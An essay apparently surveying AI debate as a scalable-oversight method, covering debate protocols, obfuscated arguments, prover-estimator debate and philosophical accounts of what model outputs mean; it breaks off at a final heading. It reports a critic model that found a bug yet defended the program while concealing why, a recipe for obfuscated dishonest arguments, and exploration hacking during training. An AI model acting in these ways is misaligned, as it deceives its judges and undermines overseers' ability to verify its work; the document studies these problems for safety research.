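# When Model Outputs Count as Arguments in AI Debate

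## Debate as oversight and three ways to use a model's output

AI debate is a way of supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models argue about a question, or about an answer that one of them has given, and a judge decides which claim or answer is right. The judge is a person or a weaker model. Developers can use the verdict to check a single answer or as a reward for training the models. Researchers class debate as a method of scalable oversight, which addresses how people can keep supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol in that field.

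In AI debate, the judge learns what is true from what models say. People learn from one another by following an argument, taking someone's word, or noticing that the speaker has blushed. A judge can treat a model's output in any of these three ways, and each requires something different of the model.

### The problem and the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, as with a robot doing a backflip. For even harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is right, because it is too difficult to follow or its flaw is too subtle. One could also train the system to point out flaws, but the person may be unable to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, and the criticism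 may itself be flawed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that the full output of an autonomous agent would be very difficult even for an expert to judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compare rating such work on appearance to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert. On small tasks, an answer that looks good often is good, but on large ones the non-expert runs short of time and attention, so a persuasive answer is less likely to be sound.

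Irving and colleagues turn the regress of flaws into a zero-sum game. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner by following an instruction, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Copies of a model play against each other, much as programs have learned Go, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, developers can ask for the answer and skip the debate.

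The paper uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of beaches, prices and weather. The debate follows a single line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, and ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

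Debate as oversight rests on the premise, stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their reasoning is that a liar must keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They imagine a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed it shows a dog, so he has to explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass. Then he has to explain why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If the premise holds, Irving and colleagues hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

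Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question, although they prove that debate can take an idealised judge far beyond what it could work out alone. They support the premise with one small experiment, in which two programs claimed different labels for a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a judge program. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest player and a lying one chose the six pixels, the honest label won 88.9% of the time. That is encouraging, but the players could reveal only true pixels, whereas debaters who use language can make false statements. Irving and colleagues also worry that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes, since the opponent may then have no premise to work from that the judge accepts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* raises the related concern that when the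 truth and a sophisticated lie are both beyond the judge's powers of reasoning, the judge may have no reliable way to tell them apart.

### Consultancy, and who picks the side

To test whether opposition helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In some versions, the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the set-up to Michael and colleagues in 2023, and notes that everyday use has the same structure, since a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy to simulate training on human ratings. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a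 result.

Experimenters must also decide whether to tell the model which position to defend (an assigned side) or let it pick (a chosen side). In the original proposal, models choose their sides, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage because nobody has to lie. For their experiments, though, they fixed in advance which player would be honest and which would lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model that learned to play optimally would become honest.

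Whether a consultant is assigned a side or chooses one affects how strong a baseline consultancy is for debate. A consultant with an assigned side usually defends the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy and can make debate look better than it is. Open consultancy, where the consultant chooses, removes that handicap. Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues (2024) tested both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant was right, but when it was wrong they did worse if it had chosen its side, perhaps because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. When the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer, judges were much more accurate if it faced an opponent in chosen-side debate than if it argued alone.

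Whether a model was assigned its side or chose it also affects what a judge can infer when it defends an answer. If a coin toss decided the side, the fact that the model defends the answer is no evidence that the answer is right, and the judge must rely on the quality of the defence alone. If a capable model chose the side, its choice is itself some evidence that the answer is right.

### Argument, testimony and symptom

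An act can be evidence apart from its content. This is one half of a distinction that Grice (1957) made famous in the philosophy of language with *Meaning*. He called this half natural meaning, and his example, "Those spots mean measles," is true only if the patient has measles. By contrast, three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken, because that is what the conductor means by them.

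On Grice's analysis, to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that intention. He compares showing a husband a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife with showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if somebody had left it in his room by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. Grice adds that the recognition must be for the audience "a reason and not merely a cause." If a man blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt would still not mean anything in this sense.

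A judge who uses a debater's output as a symptom treats it as evidence about whatever caused it, as a doctor treats spots. A symptom only has to be more common when the condition is present. This is a looser standard than Grice's natural meaning, which rules out error by definition. The judge also doesn't have to understand the output, since the length of a speech or a refusal to answer can be a symptom.

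Someone who uses the output as testimony believes it because of the speaker's knowledge, honesty or assurance. This is what ordinarily happens when someone tells us something, and it is the use most like the bus bell. If the conductor is careless, or rings the bell for fun, the passengers at the stop lose their reason to believe that the bus is full.

An output is an argument when the judge uses it for its content, the content supports the conclusion regardless of who produced it, and the judge can assess that support. A valid proof, for example, proves its theorem even if it is unsigned. Similarly, Grice's photograph is evidence no matter how it came into the room. But an argument, unlike the photograph, consists of words, so the judge has to understand them before they can support anything.

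A judge may use the same sentence in all three ways. Advocates of debate mostly have argument in mind. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that a person ends up fully understanding why an answer is correct, with little deference to the model. But the original proposal relies on symptoms more than that hope suggests. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can estimate which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game, without being able to evaluate the moves. In their photograph game, each debater may reveal one pixel, and if Bob does not use his to rebut a claim of Alice's, they treat this as an admission that the claim is true. The holiday debate also relies partly on symptoms. The judge can assess the point about expedited passports as an argument, but the step from "Bob's last point stands" to "Bali is the better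 choice" also depends on Alice's silence, which is good evidence only if she was able and motivated to find a reply.

### Supporting reasons and producing reasons

The claim that debate works if the debaters' outputs track reasons can mean two things, because "reason" has two senses. A supporting reason is a fact that counts in favour of a claim. For example, the fact that a passport won't arrive in time supports the claim that its owner shouldn't choose Bali, whether or not anybody mentions it. A producing reason is what led the model to its answer, which might be a regularity in its training data, a hint in the question, or an instruction to defend one side.

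The claim may be that debaters state reasons that really support their answers, and would state different ones if the facts were different. Or it may be that the reasons they state match the ones that produced their answers, a property researchers call faithfulness. Neither claim implies the other. A pupil who copies a classmate's valid proof gives reasons that support the answer but had nothing to do with how he got it. An estate agent who admits to recommending a house for the commission reveals what produced the recommendation, but gives the buyer no reason to buy.

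Irving and colleagues use the reason for an answer to mean its supporting reasons, the entire tree of points and counterpoints that bear on the question. A debate traces one path through this tree, and the rules do not reward a debater for disclosing what led it to its answer. A transcript can reach a correct conclusion without containing either the reasons that support it or the reasons that led the model to it. In pilot debates on mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models reached right answers through nonsensical steps, and the same happened on olympiad problems published only a few months earlier. Those steps did not support the answers, and it is hard to believe that they produced them.

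### One objection to one program

A case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows how far the uses can diverge. In the experiment, a proposer wrote a program, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The task was to construct a rooted tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to s, or to print "No" if no such tree exists. A vertex's subtree size is the number of vertices at or below it. The program's only check for sums that are too small is whether s is less than n.

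That test is too weak. The sum is smallest when every other vertex is a child of the root. The root then contributes n and each of the other n − 1 vertices contributes 1, so the minimum is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1, which is 5 for three vertices. Suppose a critic tells the judge that the minimum is 2n − 1, so the program must fail on n = 3, s = 3.

The judge can treat the objection as an argument and trace the case. Since 3 is not less than 3, the program does not stop. It prints "Yes" and a tree in which both remaining vertices hang from the root. The subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, but the input required 3. This one failure shows that the program is wrong, and it would do so even if the objection had come from a random text generator.

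A judge with no time to trace anything might accept the objection as testimony, because the critic is the better programmer and has presumably checked. The objection's reliability then depends on the critic's skill and candour. It becomes weaker evidence if the judge learns that the critic was ordered to object.

When a judge treats an objection as a symptom, it matters only because this critic objects more often to wrong programs than to right ones. Counts that Elasky and colleagues give for 976 programs, 26% of them wrong, imply that the critic objected to about 73% of the wrong programs and about 5% of the right ones. An objection therefore raises the probability of error from 26% to about 85%, even if the judge reads only the word "disagree". But this method gives good and bad objections the same weight. On another problem, the same critic rejected a correct program after a trace that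 left out one of the program's own updates to a variable. A judge treating that objection as a symptom would still have put the probability of error at about 85%. The objection had no value as an argument, and a judge who redid the trace would have found the missing step.

In their commentary on the tree debate, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with arguing from the 2n − 1 bound. But the full transcript, which they also print, shows that the critic's official stance was to agree with the program. It listed five inputs as checked and passed, including n = 2, s = 2, although the only tree with two vertices has a sum of 3. In the reasoning printed before its first speech, the critic derived the 2n − 1 bound and noted that the program would wrongly accept that input. It then turned to an instruction not to change position, and in the speech it defended the program.

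The judge still traced n = 3, s = 3, and marked both the program and the critic wrong. Without a critic, it had accepted the same program after retracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. It is unclear whether the judge could see the critic's printed reasoning or found the bound unaided. It also had a clue from the proposer, who urged it in the second speech not to give weight to boundary inputs such as n = 2, s = 2. A suspicious reader could take that as a sign of a bug.

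The judge would have accepted a broken program if it had taken the critic's speeches as testimony. It would also have done so if it had treated the critic's agreement as a symptom, since this critic's agreement lowers the probability of error from 26% to about 9%. The supporting reason that settled the matter, the 2n − 1 bound, appears in neither debater's speeches. If the printed reasoning is any guide to what drove the critic's defence, the producing reason was an instruction to hold its position, which the critic did not mention to the judge. The judge reached the right verdict because it was able to check a small case and did so. On harder questions, a judge may have no such case to check and will have to rely on the debaters in some way. It then matters what each use of an output requires of the model that produces it and of the judge.

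## Debates in which the judge can check the disputed step

In the debate about the tree program, the judge reached the right verdict by tracing one small case. Complexity theorists have designed debate protocols that narrow every dispute to a step of about that size. In these protocols, the debaters must play well and the judge must get the last step right, but the debaters don't have to believe what they say or care about the truth.

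### A sum of eight numbers

Suppose a list holds the numbers 3, 7, 2, 5, 4, 6, 1 and 8, which add up to 36. The judge can add two numbers and look up one number on the list, but doesn't have time to go through all of it. Alice claims the total is 42. She must split her claim into subtotals for the first four numbers and the last four, and Bob picks the half he disputes. She then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

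| Alice's claim | Her split | True values | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers total 42 | 17 + 25 | 17 + 19 | the last four |
| The last four total 25 | 10 + 15 | 10 + 9 | the last two |
| The last two total 15 | 7 + 8 | 1 + 8 | the seventh number |

The judge looks up the seventh number and finds a 1 where Alice said 7, so Bob wins.

Alice could not have avoided losing by splitting her total differently. At each stage the judge checks that her two subtotals add up to the figure she is defending. If both subtotals were true, their sum would be true, so when the figure is false, at least one subtotal is false and Bob can pick it. After three splits, that subtotal is a single number. If Alice had claimed 36 and split it truthfully, she would have won against any opponent, because every number on the list would have matched what she said. With a million numbers, the game takes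 only 20 splits.

The seventh number is wrong whether Alice lied, made a mistake or guessed, and whether Bob acted out of honesty or spite. It would be just as wrong if Bob had reached it by tossing a coin at every stage.

The verdict does not establish whether Alice's total is correct, however. A loss shows that she said something false, but she could have claimed the correct total of 36, split it wrongly as 11 + 25, and lost. If she wins, the judge has confirmed only one of her numbers. Her win is evidence for the whole total only if Bob wanted to find a false half and could have found it if there was one. This condition, which also applied to silence in the holiday debate, does not require Bob to be honest.

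### Optimal play and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below a huge number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she has wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single number remains. The judge only adds, subtracts and checks whether that number is prime. Counting the primes directly would take exponentially many steps in the number of digits of the upper limit.

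They generalise this through an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. In the analogy, a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. It runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P. If one debater may offer a solution for the judge to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can settle problems in NP.

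Adding a second debater extends the range of problems that debate can settle. Alice now wins if she can make some statement x such that the judge accepts her answer whatever reply y Bob gives. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge. Further turns add further quantifiers. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows directly from a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem.

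*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide in this setting, the judge can reach a verdict by reading only a number of bits of the transcript proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" because they do not expect any trainable model to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example of summing eight numbers, Bob has to know the true subtotals, and if the list had 2¹⁰⁰ entries, he could not find them by adding.

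### What honesty costs the debaters

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, look for protocols under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. They model a task as a set of plain-language instructions, some of which call for human judgment. They represent that judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge can ask actual people only a few questions.

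In one version, Alice writes out every step of the work, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power (log T is about 20 when T is a million). The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a single question to the oracle, and the number of human judgments stays constant regardless of T. In this version, participants can cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that cannot communicate with one another.

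People often disagree, so another version has Alice predict what share of them would agree with a judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges her prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

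Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long task, so the theorem includes a limit on their effect. If no single judgment's probability shifts by more than δ, the final answer's probability may shift by at most K × δ. The judge then needs a number of human judgments proportional to K². For a task of a million steps, this saves effort only if K is well below 1,000.

These protocols apply to work that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. Alice has to write all of it out, even though the judge looks at only one step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible. Reasoning that is short in a form another AI can judge may become far too long to produce when every step has to be clear to a human. The natural remedy is to return to splitting, so that Alice expands only the disputed part.

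### Flaws that neither side can find

Experiments with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions, exposed a weakness in splitting. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, as he did with the eight numbers, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. So he has to guess, and after many splits the judge will almost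 certainly be looking at a range that contains no factors.

Alice can also make Bob's complaint about his own argument. His case rests on a proof that the quick test works, and she can reply that some step in that proof must be wrong, though she can't say which. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might not be fooled by this, since mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of the number. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two that they print contain about 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater.

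A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing whether its answer is true. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon accumulates useful false premises without needing to know which ones are false.

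Barnes and Christiano saw that comparing such arguments with the reasoning that led the debater to its answer would flag honest debaters too. A debater who reaches a correct answer through intuition or a shortcut still has to give the judge a different argument, with steps the judge can follow. A difference between the argument and the debater's own reasoning is therefore not a sign that the argument is bad. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably turn up a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

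### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how probable they are, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the next round, she splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates the probabilities of the new pieces. If these estimates are inconsistent with his earlier one, Alice scores in proportion to the gap, provided she was right about its direction. At the last step, Bob's estimate is checked against a human judgment.

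Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with rejecting Alice's main claim. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob is only ten percentage points off. If she does the same one level down, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains little from an obfuscated argument, even though Bob never finds the error.

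Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this game, an honest Alice can secure a positive expected score against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her splits meet a condition called stability. They also prove that for any Alice who often answers wrongly, there is a Bob who lowers her average score and needs computing power comparable to hers, as long as each split has few parts. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly on nearly all questions.

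Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose that each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and that the errors may coincide in any way. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. The majority disappears if a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4.

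An argument that needs all q of its subclaims is as unstable as an argument with q subclaims can be. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is false, the conclusion always fails, even though each subclaim has only a 1/q chance of being the false one, so ρ = q. The sum of eight numbers is an example, with ρ = 2 at every split into two parts.

Without stability, Bob could reject a true claim by slightly misstating each of his estimates for the subclaims, and Alice would have no large error to point to. The protocol therefore rejects true answers whose only available support is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to depend on every step, and keep estimates for looser evidence.

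Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the idea in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes praised the formal work there but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. The objection was that the original difficulty lay in telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. This seems right for the physics debates, because their honest arguments were also fragile. It is still unclear how often real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving expect stability when many independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but they ask whether a human judge could tell that the pieces are independent.

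The June 2025 preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who are co-authors on the present version, found and corrected the mistake. The corrected proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers at every step, and obtaining those would take exponential computing power. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

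### How much a random check can catch

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaced the estimates with a simpler rule for the same class of questions. When Alice splits a claim, Bob can either choose a subclaim to pursue or show that the split is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses.

Suppose a claim stands if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support the claim. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead win by objecting that the majority is too sensitive to small errors.

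More generally, if ρ measures the sensitivity of each split, Bob can choose subclaims so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to a false subclaim. Over d stages, his chance of leading the judge to a falsehood is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 papers at each of three stages and ρ = 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, although the full tree has 970,299 end points. Repeating the debate makes detection close to certain. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and the guarantee covers each question, whereas the prover-estimator result holds on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But for the sum of eight numbers, the formula gives 1/2³, or one in eight, which is no better than looking up one number at random.

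*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. If the best way to split a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d stages, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. To check delicate arguments with far fewer queries, a protocol would have to exploit some structure in the way people judge.

When an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need Bob. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives conditions under which a judge can verify a single model's work with spot checks. It suggests that people could make some tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several judges.

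### Whether training finds the winning strategy

A model may not learn a winning strategy even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not initially know which arguments the judge will accept. They face a series of questions, propose an answer to each, argue, and see only the judge's verdict, never the correct answer. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still present counterarguments to the judge, but they choose them to learn from the verdict.

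Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models of about a billion parameters in prover-estimator debate, which produced uninformative play and exploitation of the estimator. The result is weak evidence about stronger systems because the models were very small and, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

A safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the most explicit list of what debate would need. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Under the sketch, developers would have to show that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game makes it mostly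 honest, that it will stay mostly honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, regardless of what the agent believes.

The agent's motives matter to one of the assumptions. A model might avoid a winning counterargument during training because it does not want people to know about that argument, and training cannot reinforce a move the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet has a robust way to rule it out. They also assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough and that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, for which they rely on stability. They do not think developers can currently make a strong safety argument along these lines.

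### When the judge gets the last step wrong

Suppose the judge in the eight-number example always misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7. Alice claims 42 and splits it as before. Bob picks the false half every time and leads the judge to the seventh number, where the judge sees a 7 and rules for Alice. If Alice had claimed the true total, 36, Bob could have won by leading the judge to the same number. A judge who checked one number at random would meet the misread digit one time in eight, but debaters who know about the weakness can make every debate end at that digit.

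Many of the theorems exclude this case through how they define a correct answer. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgment, so for this judge the correct total would be 42. That paper's own guarantees instead include the rate at which the person makes errors in carrying out checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for varying opinions in their 2023 paper, but leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

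*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats debate as a way to skip steps in a computation that consults people at its end points and is too large to run in full. If people's errors would lead the full computation to a bad answer, a faithful shortcut gives the same bad answer. Errors also do more harm during learning. Lechner and colleagues show that on some problems that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each guess, k wrong answers need add little more than k mistakes over a long run.

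Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges each misjudge a step 10% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three misread the same digit, the majority verdict is wrong too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly reports that panels of seven AI judges became more accurate through deliberation when they combined different models, but not when all seven were copies of one model.

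### Answers without checkable steps

These protocols work only for answers that have steps to check, even if the judge never errs. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising over data, and debate mainly verifies the first. They observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify in full.

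A judge who can check the steps behind a claim can ignore how the debater arrived at it. The formal papers define a debater only as a rule for producing the next message from the question and the messages so far, so their proofs apply whether or not the debater is honest. But if an expert's confidence rests on trained perception, the judge has no disputed step to check, and has to ask how the expert reached the answer and whether that process is usually right.

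## What a debater's sentences are for

To know whether a debater's outputs are usually right, we need to know what training has selected for. Some philosophers of language explain meaning in a similar way, by what a form of words has done for speakers and hearers in the past. On their account, the function of a debater's sentences could be to describe the world, or only to win the debate.

### Signals that last because both sides gain

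The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Its central notion is proper function. Roughly, an item has the proper function of producing an effect if it is a copy of earlier items that had that effect, and it exists partly because they had it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

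Words and grammatical forms also have proper functions, but theirs depend on both speakers and hearers. Speakers stop using a form if nobody responds to it, and hearers stop responding if it doesn't benefit them. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan calls the effect that keeps speakers using a form and hearers responding to it a stabilizing function. This effect has to suit the purposes of both only "often enough" to keep the form in use, so a language can survive many lies.

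Descriptive signals work by corresponding to something. A honeybee's dance succeeds in sending other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. Similarly, a declarative sentence has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, which it can do only if things are as it describes. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers for which the responses are appropriate. On this view, a false statement fails at its function even if the speaker gets what he wanted from it.

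### Where a language model's words get their meaning

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that Millikan's theory can cover language models because it does not require the speaker to have any particular mental state. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence, the ant has not used the sentence, because the sentence's function does not help explain the trail. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous record of people using words for their purposes. Grindrod suggests that it learns what leads people to reuse a word, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it. A program that chose each word based only on the previous one would not learn enough for the word's function to help explain its output.

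He grants that functions explain in an unusual, non-human way here. He also leaves open what determines the reference of a word such as "that" when a model uses it, because people often settle this by pointing or by what they have in mind.

If Grindrod is right, a debater's sentence "the minimum sum is 2n − 1" means what it would mean if a mathematician said it. That gives the judge content to assess, but it doesn't make the sentence reliable, since a swindler's sentences get their meaning from the history of English too. The debater's tendency to say this to this judge comes from its own training.

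### Does fine-tuning aim at the world or at the raters?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can give a model functions concerned with the world. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers then usually fine-tune it on human feedback. People rank several outputs for the same prompt by norms such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this process gives the model the further function of producing factually correct statements, because it rewards outputs that match reality. A false output is then a misrepresentation, not just an improbable string of words.

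"When Model Outputs Count as Arguments in AI Debate" does not claim that the model understands anything or has a conception of truth. A thing can also have a function without performing it well. The paper notes that prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat training as a kind of artificial selection. They think it differs from evolution in one crucial way, because mutations are random while each training step adjusts the model toward fewer errors.

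The main objection is that human raters stand between the model and the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that pretraining makes a model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that functional theories of meaning gained credibility when applied to animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model's training tests only its language, and its connection to the world comes from the raters.

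An old puzzle about toads has the same form. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, and this keeps it alive because many of them are flies. The toad's history fits both the claim that the state in its brain represents flies and the claim that it represents small, dark, moving things. Similarly, a rater who tries to reward true answers rewards the answers she believes. While her beliefs are correct, these are the same answers, so training cannot separate the two. But if a judge always misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7, training with that judge would reinforce the claim that the digit is a 7, no matter how long it went on.

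How often truth and belief differ matters more for oversight than which of them the model's states represent. When the judge traced n = 3, s = 3 through the tree program, the program's actual behaviour determined the verdict, so a reward based on that verdict would have depended on the facts. When a judge goes by overall impression, the reward depends on what impresses the judge. The objection is therefore strongest for questions the judge cannot check, which are also the questions where developers most need debate.

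A model's internal states can also mirror the world without affecting its outputs. Researchers have found states that mirror the similarities between colours or the order of historical events. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match amounts to representing the world only if the model exploits it and doing so explains the model's success at some task. A debater's task is to win, so training will strengthen its use of an accurate picture of the world only where accuracy helps it win.

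### Functions that come from people's intentions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes to ground a system's functions in what its designers, deployers and users want from it, instead of in its training. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text. The function of each of its parts is whatever that part contributes to this purpose, whether or not anyone knows about it. The paper compares these parts to minerals in Roman concrete, which form plate-like structures that resist fractures in seawater. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

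Developers run debates to get correct verdicts, so a debater's function would be whatever it contributes to a correct verdict. This suits debate well in one respect, because a debater assigned the wrong answer can still do its job by making the best available case and losing. It is less clear whether a false sentence in its argument is a malfunction, because the developers wanted a true verdict but also told the debater to defend a false answer.

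Designers' intentions also do little to predict a debater's behaviour. They define what counts as failure but don't make it rarer, just as Roman builders had the same hopes for the concrete that crumbled as for the concrete that lasted. Predicting what a debater is likely to say requires looking at what its training rewarded.

### What a reward for winning selects for

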